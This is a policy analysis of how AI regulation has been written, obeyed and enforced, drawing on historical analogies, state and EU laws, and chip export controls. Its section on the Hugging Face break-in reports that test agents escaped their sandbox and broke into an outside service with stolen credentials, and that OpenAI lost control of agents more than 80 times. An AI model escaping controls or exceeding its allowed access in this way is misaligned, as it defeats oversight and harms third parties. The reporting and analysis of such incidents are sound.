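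They used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%. This would lower economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6% a year.

Some AI developers might likewise stay just below a compute threshold. The leading companies can't do that and still compete at the frontier, so any bunching should appear among second-tier developers. If the threshold rose with the frontier, those developers would have more room to grow before reaching it.

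For anyone who wants to slow AI, the total effect matters more, and it was small. If an AI law reduced the rate of progress by 5.7%, a year's worth of progress would take about three weeks longer. French labour law wasn't meant to slow invention, so its effect can't show what a compute cap could do. But it suggests that paperwork and committees alone won't delay AI much.

They might also slow the wrong things. The entire loss in France was in minor, incremental patents. A firm that expects to cross the line wants a big gain to make it worthwhile, so it aims for something more ambitious. If AI companies reacted in the same way, red tape would reduce small improvements but not sudden leaps, which worry safety advocates most. But Aghion and colleagues cite an earlier study of multinational companies that found the opposite pattern, in which stricter employment protection reduced radical inventions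 but not incremental ones.

### Sarbanes-Oxley, a law written in a hurry

The standard example of a rushed law is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2002. The energy company Enron had gone bankrupt the previous December as its accounting fraud came to light, and the telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt in July. The stock market was falling, and an election was due in November. The Senate had delayed a bill for months, but the Act then became law within weeks.

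*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005) examined four of the Act's requirements. The Act required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, stopped auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audited, banned companies from lending money to their executives, and made chief executives and finance chiefs certify the accounts personally. Romano found that most of the existing research gave little reason to expect these measures to help investors, and that Congress had ignored it. The ban on loans began as a duty to disclose them, which two senators replaced with a ban through an amendment that the Senate adopted without debate.

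The research was more mixed than this makes it sound. One study that Romano lists compared 78 pairs of companies and found less fraud where the audit committee was fully independent and met at least twice a year. Another, of 159 pairs, found no connection between independence and whether companies had to correct their accounts.

The ideas in the Act were not new either. Reformers had been promoting several of them for years before Enron's collapse gave them an opening. Legislators in a hurry use proposals that already exist, so if an AI disaster produces a law within months, its contents will probably come from today's proposals. That is a good reason to improve those proposals now, even for people who hope Congress never needs them.

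Romano's earlier examples weaken the case for blaming haste. Congress passed a law on grain speculation in 1921 after a farming crisis whose cause it misunderstood. The securities laws of the 1930s followed the crash of 1929, but only after years of Senate hearings, and Romano considers them misdirected too. If Romano is right, the extra time didn't help, because politicians still wanted someone to punish several years later. Many economists and lawyers think much better of the 1930s laws, but if they are right, those laws are an example of crisis legislation that worked. Neither view shows that slower drafting would have produced a better Act in 2002.

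### Coffee's reply

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, accepts that such laws pass only after crashes and often contain mistakes, but argues that reformers who wait for a calmer moment will lose. Investors are numerous and badly organised, while the financial industry is compact and rich, so the industry normally gets its way. A crisis briefly changes this, because an ambitious politician can then benefit from organising everyone else. Once public attention fades, regulators water down the rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and legislators eventually weaken the law. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

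It is a little too strong to say that financial laws pass "only after crashes". *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) reviews American financial laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that other unpredictable events, such as elections and mergers, have also prompted them. But these triggers give little more reason to hope for calm deliberation.

Romano expects regulatory mistakes to last, and notes that Congress took more than sixty years to repeal the Glass-Steagall Act, a banking law from 1933. Coffee expects the industry to get rid of them quickly, along with much that was worth keeping. Sarbanes-Oxley partly fits both predictions. Its most expensive requirement turned out to be an annual audit of each company's internal financial controls, which was not one of Romano's four. Regulators rewrote the auditing standard in 2007 to make the audit cheaper, and in 2010 Congress permanently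 exempted the smallest companies. Most of the rest of the Act is still in force.

Evidence on whether the Act was worthwhile arrived slowly. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, admitted that the drafting was uneven and that nobody yet had definitive figures on costs and benefits, but thought companies were already better run because of the Act. Several years later John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan, of Harvard, reviewed more than 120 papers on it. They found that the costs had been large, especially for small companies, but had fallen over time. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but they could not say how much of the improvement was due to the Act, and they considered the research on its overall value inconclusive. With hindsight, the law that critics called "quack" looks expensive but probably did some good.

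Its history suggests which mistakes get fixed. When a rule costs well-organised companies money, they complain until somebody changes it. When a rule is too weak, the people it fails to protect may not notice until the next disaster. An AI law written in haste would probably follow the same course, since excessive strictness would hurt a handful of rich companies, while weakness would hurt the whole public. This offers some reassurance to anyone who fears that a clumsy AI law would cripple the leading companies for decades, but none to start-ups or academic researchers, who are nearly as badly organised as the public.

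A crisis can also rescue a bill that took years to prepare. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the American drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in serious trouble by the summer of 1962. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Congress passed the bill that October. It required companies, as the law still does, to prove that a drug works before selling it.

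Mistakes in corporate governance do relatively little harm. If a company has a bad audit committee, its shareholders lose money, but they can sell their shares or vote for new directors. Romano could therefore suggest making the requirements optional. An optional safety rule for AI would do little good, because most of the people at risk from an accident are not shareholders and never agreed to the risk.

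### Sunset clauses

Since politicians will always legislate in a crisis, Romano recommends requiring them to review those laws later. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Congress could do the review itself, or have the responsible agency do it every three or four years and report on the relevant research. An agency will rarely recommend abolishing its own powers, so Romano prefers a panel of outside experts. She admits that reviews take up legislators' time and that fixed dates can be awkward.

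Legislators can also renew a law without much thought. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave 16 of its surveillance powers an expiry date. The expiry date did force a debate, and Congress added some safeguards, but in 2006 it made 14 of the 16 powers permanent.

Coffee's account points to the opposite danger. When a law has a sunset clause, the industry can defeat it simply by persuading Congress to do nothing before it expires, probably after the public has stopped paying attention. The clause is good protection against a law that is too strict, but it further weakens one that is already too weak. One compromise would be to let the more dangerous powers expire, such as an official's power to suspend training at a single company, while duties to report and test continue until the legislature repeals them.

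Romano's three or four years would also be a very long time in AI. Reviewers would have to revisit an AI law every year, or whenever a model passed an agreed test, and they would need the power to tighten the rules as well as relax them.

### Nuclear power

People who argue that regulation can stop a technology usually cite American nuclear power. In the 1960s almost everyone expected nuclear power to become the main source of electricity. But the federal regulator approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, and the first of those it approved in 2012 didn't start producing power commercially until 2023.

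Safety rules for US nuclear reactors became much stricter during the 1970s, and again after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Builders often had to change a design when the reactor was half finished, which added to delays and costs. But the industry's collapse had other causes too. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates made it expensive to finance projects that took ten years to earn anything. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, and they had stopped ordering before the accident. How much of the collapse to blame on the rules is still in dispute, and we can't observe what would have happened if the rules had stayed the same.

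The case does show that a rich country can let a valuable technology stagnate for a generation without a police state or economic collapse. But one country's rules have limited reach. France decided in 1974 to build reactors as fast as it could and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. Restraint also led to deaths, because American utilities burned more coal instead, and air pollution from coal kills people every year.

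When construction resumed, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the two new reactors were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. By then, engineers had retired and suppliers had closed or moved on. A short cap on AI might leave an overhang of unused methods, but the nuclear experience suggests that a very long halt could shrink the stock of usable methods as researchers find other careers and know-how is lost. The comparison is imperfect because an AI method can be published for anyone to use, whereas much of the skill in building a reactor is held by people who have built one.

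### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once in most refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In the 1970s chemists worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers switched to other propellants. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

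This was quick for a treaty. The governments signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and the first version was too weak, since it only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But the treaty improved over time, because the negotiators had expected to get things wrong and made it easy to correct. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and the members can then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, which binds every member without a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their own deadline to 1996. The world has since eliminated nearly all CFC production.

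People still have refrigerators, but the Montreal Protocol changed the chemicals inside them. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely and nobody would pay extra for a safer chemical. The prospect of a treaty created a market for alternatives. A law that required AI developers to show that their models were safe might likewise create a market for safer designs that aren't profitable today. However, chemists already had a good idea of which molecules might replace CFCs, and nobody has a comparable list for advanced AI. The first substitutes also included a large family of chemicals, the HFCs, that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce those too.

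The treaty gave developing countries about ten extra years and money to help them switch, and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Even so, scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Scientists could detect the cheating because CFCs escape into the air and drift around the world. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the air, although it does use a lot of electricity.

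| | US nuclear power | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Four main reactor builders, dozens of utilities | A few large chemical companies, and many smaller ones | Five to ten leading developers, with open-weight rivals months behind |
| What outsiders can see | Every building site | Traces in the air worldwide | Data centres, but not what the chips are doing |
| Speed of change | About a decade per plant | Several years to change a product | New models several times a year |
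| Substitutes | Coal and gas | Other chemicals | Older models for many uses, nothing equivalent for the hardest ones |

For a regulator, AI looks most promising in the first row and least promising in the third. The Montreal Protocol took nine years to go from signature to a complete phase-out in rich countries, and people count it among the fastest successes in environmental diplomacy.

Whether substitutes exist may matter even more. Americans without nuclear power still had electricity, so few of them missed it. A company barred from building a better AI model can't buy the same capability elsewhere, so it will fight the rule much harder. But people who are happy with current models lose nothing from a limit on future ones.

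### How common is restraint?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that people give up or delay tempting technologies all the time. Her examples include nuclear power, human cloning, genetic modification, geoengineering (cooling the planet on purpose) and much medical research. For instance, doctors can test a vaccine quickly by deliberately infecting volunteers, but ethical rules make these human challenge trials very rare, and governments hardly used them even during the Covid pandemic. Grace suspects that people overlook the drug industry because they are used to its pace. She also asks sceptics why higher costs and legal obstacles could never slow a technology down, when everyone agrees that more money can speed one up.

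This is a convincing answer to anyone who says that no technology can ever be slowed. It is much weaker evidence of how often attempts succeed, because Grace's list consists of cases chosen because restraint worked. If governments had tried to hold back 200 technologies and succeeded with 20, the list of 20 would look impressive, but the success rate would be 10%. Working out the true rate would require a complete list of attempts, compiled without knowing how they ended, and nobody has one. The bias can also run the other way, since some technologies may have been abandoned so early, for lack of permission or money, that no historian has heard of them.

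Dickinson's history has the same problem in reverse. It includes panics about elevators and magazines, which look silly now, and a reader could conclude that all fear of new technology is silly. A list that began with thalidomide, asbestos and leaded petrol would leave the opposite impression.

It is also hard to tell how tempting a technology was. Nobody has cloned an army of soldiers, but there may be little military reason to want one. The strongest examples are those where someone clearly stood to gain a lot, but people also cheat in those cases. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to develop them. Because the programme was secret, an honest list of successes would for years have included the treaty without qualification.

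Sceptics can fairly say that no case on these lists combines huge commercial value, a danger that experts still dispute, and a need for several countries to act quickly. Medicines probably come closest. They are extremely valuable, a few large companies dominate the industry, and most rich countries require tests before sale. After the American drug law of 1962, far fewer new drugs reached the market each year, although the decline had started earlier and economists still argue about how much of it the law caused. The system has lasted more than sixty years, and companies mostly obey it. But a drug company earns nothing from a new medicine until the regulator approves it, whereas an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research the day it finishes training.

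## How AI safety laws have been obeyed and enforced

Unlike a drug company, an AI company in America or Europe can normally release a model without asking a regulator first. The AI safety laws passed so far mostly require companies to publish a plan for managing the worst risks and keep to it. Complying costs companies little, but nobody can tell whether a company has kept to its plan without seeing what it does in private.

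### Three American states

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. New York and Illinois chose the same threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which KPMG's (2026) comparison of the three laws defines as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates.

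The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment they make of their internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer names another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Every covered developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

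Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or report, making a false statement about its risks, or breaking its own published safety framework, whose commitments it is free to choose.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but its final version is close to SB 53. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the remaining differences minor but meaningful. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

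Illinois added outside audits with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Every year, an independent auditor must check whether a company is following its own framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). The reporting and whistleblower rules take effect before the framework and audit rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

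| Law | Compute threshold | Duties start | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | January 2026 | Summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | January 2027 | A dedicated oversight office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Annual outside audits |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties on models | 10^25 FLOP | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Power to test, restrict or withdraw a model |

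Since the New York and Illinois laws haven't started, the American record consists of one state and less than one year.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company can show it complies by following a Code of Practice, which experts finished in July 2025. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

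For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers.

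The EU has postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, that many member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities, and that complying without either would be needlessly expensive. The postponement did not change the duties on frontier models, so it is poor evidence that Europe is giving up on regulating them.

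### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on whether companies obey AI laws comes from a New York City hiring law that is much more modest than the AI safety laws. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify applicants. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

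Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, as a job applicant might. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. It applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer without an audit might be ignoring the law, might have decided that its software doesn't count, or might not use any. An outsider can't tell which, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

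The New York State Comptroller then audited the city department responsible for enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right place. The department relied mainly on complaints, which was never likely to work because people who don't get a job rarely know that software rejected them.

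A frontier AI law avoids part of this problem because everyone knows roughly which companies it covers. But those companies still decide for themselves whether an incident is serious enough to report and whether their own framework required a particular precaution.

### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made its first accusation less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against such a model acting contrary to its instructions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. OpenAI conceded that its framework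 was "ambiguous".

Gallagher gives the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI itself said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, on which its defence depended. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both thought the framework's meaning was clear. But no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

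The second, simpler accusation concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, in which the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI did assess them under its older Preparedness Framework, but that document has no category for loss of control. The company says it is confident that it has complied.

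Whoever is right, the second complaint was much easier to make, because anyone can see whether a rating is missing from a published document. The first dispute depended on what a company meant by its own words and on an ability that nobody knew how to test.

Google's case falls somewhere between the two. In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked for them, Google first pointed to the evaluation of the older model, then said it had done additional ones. Gallagher suspects that the update ran on a new model that Google didn't announce until a week later, though only Google could confirm this.

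Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. The law had been in force for seven months.

### What outsiders can check

METR has had better access to AI companies than almost any other outsider. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing their own aims was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the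 public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A regulator that read only the published report would therefore have formed too favourable a view, and under SB 53 California gets mostly published documents and short summaries. Requiring companies to send summaries of any risk assessments they make also gives them an incentive to assess less, since they would then have less to disclose.

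Voluntary access has limits too. Mission Local reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let them examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They had little choice but to accept these limits, because no law gave them a right of access.

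### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment, with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the environment's only service with an outside connection. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, and OpenAI did not connect it to its testing until days later, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

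This was just the sort of event that people had in mind when they asked for incident reporting, yet a California official told the Assembly that it "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. All three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, and three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties. The fourth doesn't, but it has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

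- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour;
- it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The agents certainly got around their controls, but whether they deceived anyone depends on what counts as deception. KQED reads the second condition as excluding the evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the condition was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not an escape. They consider the third condition the hardest to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small.

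They mainly object that a company often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the investigation that a report is meant to start. Even when an incident must be reported, the report now needs little more than a date and a short summary. They want companies to report anything unexpected that reveals dangerous skills or a security failure, and officials to have the power to ask follow-up questions.

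SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, might have done better. It would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the break-in. Wiener wrote both bills and was running for Congress when he said so. An audit also might not have found a flaw that OpenAI's engineers had missed, but it would have given somebody outside the company a reason to ask, months earlier, how OpenAI monitored its tests. Ball's argument that California lost little by waiting looks weaker than it did in 2025.

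### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are decades older than SB 53 and apply to every kind of business. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and pay penalties. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

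OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The case is at its earliest stage. A judge will have to decide whether testing an AI model can be a public nuisance, and a dispute of this size could easily take years.

The investigation has already produced information that SB 53 didn't. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta got this number through his general investigative powers, though he complains that OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with public blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Alabama has no frontier AI law like SB 53, but its attorney general announced a subpoena over the same incident in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*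 (2026). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to users.

General law has put more pressure on AI companies than the laws written for them. But an attorney general can usually sue over a nuisance or a false statement only after something has gone wrong, and the company doesn't know beforehand exactly what a court will require.

### When a fine is large enough

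A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities detect and punish a breach, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. Under SB 53, *F* is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so the company takes in the maximum fine roughly every eight minutes.

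An example with invented numbers shows how the gain from breaking a rule differs from revenue. Suppose that following its own framework properly would delay Anthropic's next model by a week, and that the model will raise revenue by 5%. The delay would cost about $65 million in sales. If half of that would have gone on extra computing and other costs, the gain from avoiding the delay, *G*, is about $32 million. A fine of $1 million wouldn't deter the breach even if punishment were certain. If the chance of punishment were one in four, the fine would have to be about $130 million.

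The attorney general could count several violations. OpenAI's three releases each lacked tiers in four categories, so if a court counted each of the 12 missing ratings separately, the maximum penalty would be $12 million. That is still only about an hour and a half of revenue for a company of Anthropic's size.

The calculation changes for duties that cost little to fulfil. If a safety framework takes $300,000 of staff time to write, a fine of $1 million is ample, because anyone can check whether a company has published one and *p*, the chance of being caught, is therefore close to 1. SB 53's penalties should therefore be effective at getting companies to publish documents but not at getting them to delay a profitable model, which fits the record so far.

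Europe's fines are on another scale. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate for a year, 3% of it would be about $2 billion. A fine of that size would deter the breach in the example even if the chance of punishment were only 1.6%. (The EU calculates the fine from the previous year's revenue, so a company that is growing very fast would pay less than this relative to its current size.)

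Taking away a company's profits from a breach, as Bonta wants to do, seems like a natural remedy, but on its own it isn't enough. A company that loses only its gain when caught, and keeps it otherwise, still comes out ahead on average. To deter it, the extra penalty must satisfy

*F* > *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

With a one-in-four chance of punishment, this is three times the gain, or nearly $100 million in the example. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

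A court order can matter more than any of these sums. Suppose a judge could bar the company from selling its newest model for 30 days. If that model brings in 40% of the company's revenue and half of those sales would move to its older models, the company would lose about $1.1 billion in sales. Even a 5% chance of such an order is an expected loss of $55 million, which may outweigh the gain from the breach when a guaranteed fine of $1 million does not. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, so California had to rely on other laws to ask for such an order.

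### Liability and reputation

Lawsuits by victims add to the expected cost of carelessness, but they work worst for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a careless test has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the company is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion, so it would refuse to pay $3 billion for a precaution worth far more than that to everyone else.

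Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for the harm it caused. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests making the leading AI developers buy insurance against catastrophes. Because an insurer might have to pay, it would inspect the developers, charge careless ones more and perhaps fund safety research. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else now bears the loss, and insurers competing for customers have sometimes set premiums too low or accepted superficial compliance. Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers themselves, that covers only the catastrophic risks ordinary policies exclude. He doesn't expect the industry to set this up unless the law requires it. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research.

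Reputation has produced the most visible change in behaviour. In August 2026 OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). No AI safety law required this and nobody had fined the company. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later, though it had probably finished most of the work on that model already. The release therefore doesn't prove that the promise was empty, but outsiders can't measure how much OpenAI slowed down.

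### How much of this was due to haste

SB 53 followed long deliberation and was not a hurried response to a crisis. California spent most of 2024 arguing about SB 1047, and the governor then asked a group of experts for advice before the legislature finalized SB 53. The July 2025 version followed the experts' recommendation to use outside assessors. It would have required annual audits of large developers starting in 2030, to give an auditing profession time to develop, according to the California Assembly analysis.

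By September, legislators had removed the audits from the bill. According to a later California Assembly analysis, the last amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The small fine and the narrow definition of an incident, the two features that failed most clearly in 2026, were therefore political choices, since legislators had given up stronger versions of both.

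New York's law had a similar history. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib 2025) describes a bill with penalties of $10 million to $30 million, about ten times what New York enacted. The legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence. More time gave opponents more chances to weaken the law, as Coffee's account of financial reform would predict.

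Some of the vagueness was also deliberate. Nobody knows the best way to make a frontier model safe, so legislators let each company write its own rules, and Ball has defended SB 53 for this reason. But a company can write a rule loosely and later choose the reading that suits it, as the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of doing. Spending a few more months drafting the law wouldn't have fixed that, because the ambiguous sentence was in OpenAI's document.

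New York City officials also took their time with the hiring law. The council passed it in 2021, and the city postponed enforcement while it wrote detailed rules. The law failed because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them, and because the department in charge hardly looked for violations. More inspectors would have helped the department find violations, but they wouldn't have done much to stop employers from deciding they were exempt.

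The EU's timetable for high-risk AI is the clearest case of rules being set before anyone had worked out how to apply them. In 2024, legislators fixed the start date on the assumption that technical standards would be ready, but they weren't. The Act had by then been under negotiation for three years, so the mistake was underestimating how long standards take to write, rather than rushing the law. The EU corrected it by delaying the rules for 16 months. During the delay, people whom an algorithm turns down for a job or a loan go without the protection the Act was meant to give them.

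No legislature has yet regulated frontier AI within weeks of a disaster, so none of these laws is a good test of what happens when one does. California's new bills, which would have the state assign evaluators to the large developers, may come closest.

### What companies did differently

The laws did change what companies publish. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how it meets California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework's four risk categories are the ones the Code requires companies to assess, including loss of control, which is missing from the framework OpenAI had written for itself. So the Code led OpenAI to make a promise about loss of control. A watchdog then used SB 53 to accuse OpenAI of breaking that promise.

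It is hard to say how much more the laws achieved. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, but most of SB 53's duties hadn't yet taken effect, and the leading companies had already promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The voluntary promises were often weak. In August 2025 xAI said it wouldn't release a model that lied more than half the time on a standard test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the limit didn't apply to coding models. If SB 53 had been in force, California could at least have taken xAI to court over that explanation.

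Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic's detailed voluntary policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't meet certain safety standards. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate, thinner document to comply with the law. Gallagher criticises this document for defining risk levels without tying any binding precautions to them. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't bind itself while rivals were "blazing ahead". SB 53 probably didn't cause that change, but it did nothing to prevent it, because a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

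Illinois's auditors will face the same difficulty in 2028. They will check each company against the framework it wrote, and a company with an undemanding framework should pass easily. Gallagher would prefer something like American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. AI has no such board yet, and AI standards would need revising far more often than accounting rules.

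## Chip export controls and orders to withdraw AI models

American officials have restrained AI most directly with export controls, a much older kind of law that limits what companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in June 2026 it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. The chip controls offer evidence on whether a government can slow developers by limiting their compute, and the order against Anthropic on how quickly it can withdraw a finished model.

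### Four years of changing chip rules

The US Commerce Department announced the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Unusually, the government had acted on AI before the public was worried about it, and the controls came "with remarkably little media attention", according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

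The first rule set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. One limit was a score for processing power:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

One limit was 4,800. The other capped a chip's data exchange with its neighbours at 600 gigabytes per second. Thousands of chips work together to train a large model, so slow links between them waste time.

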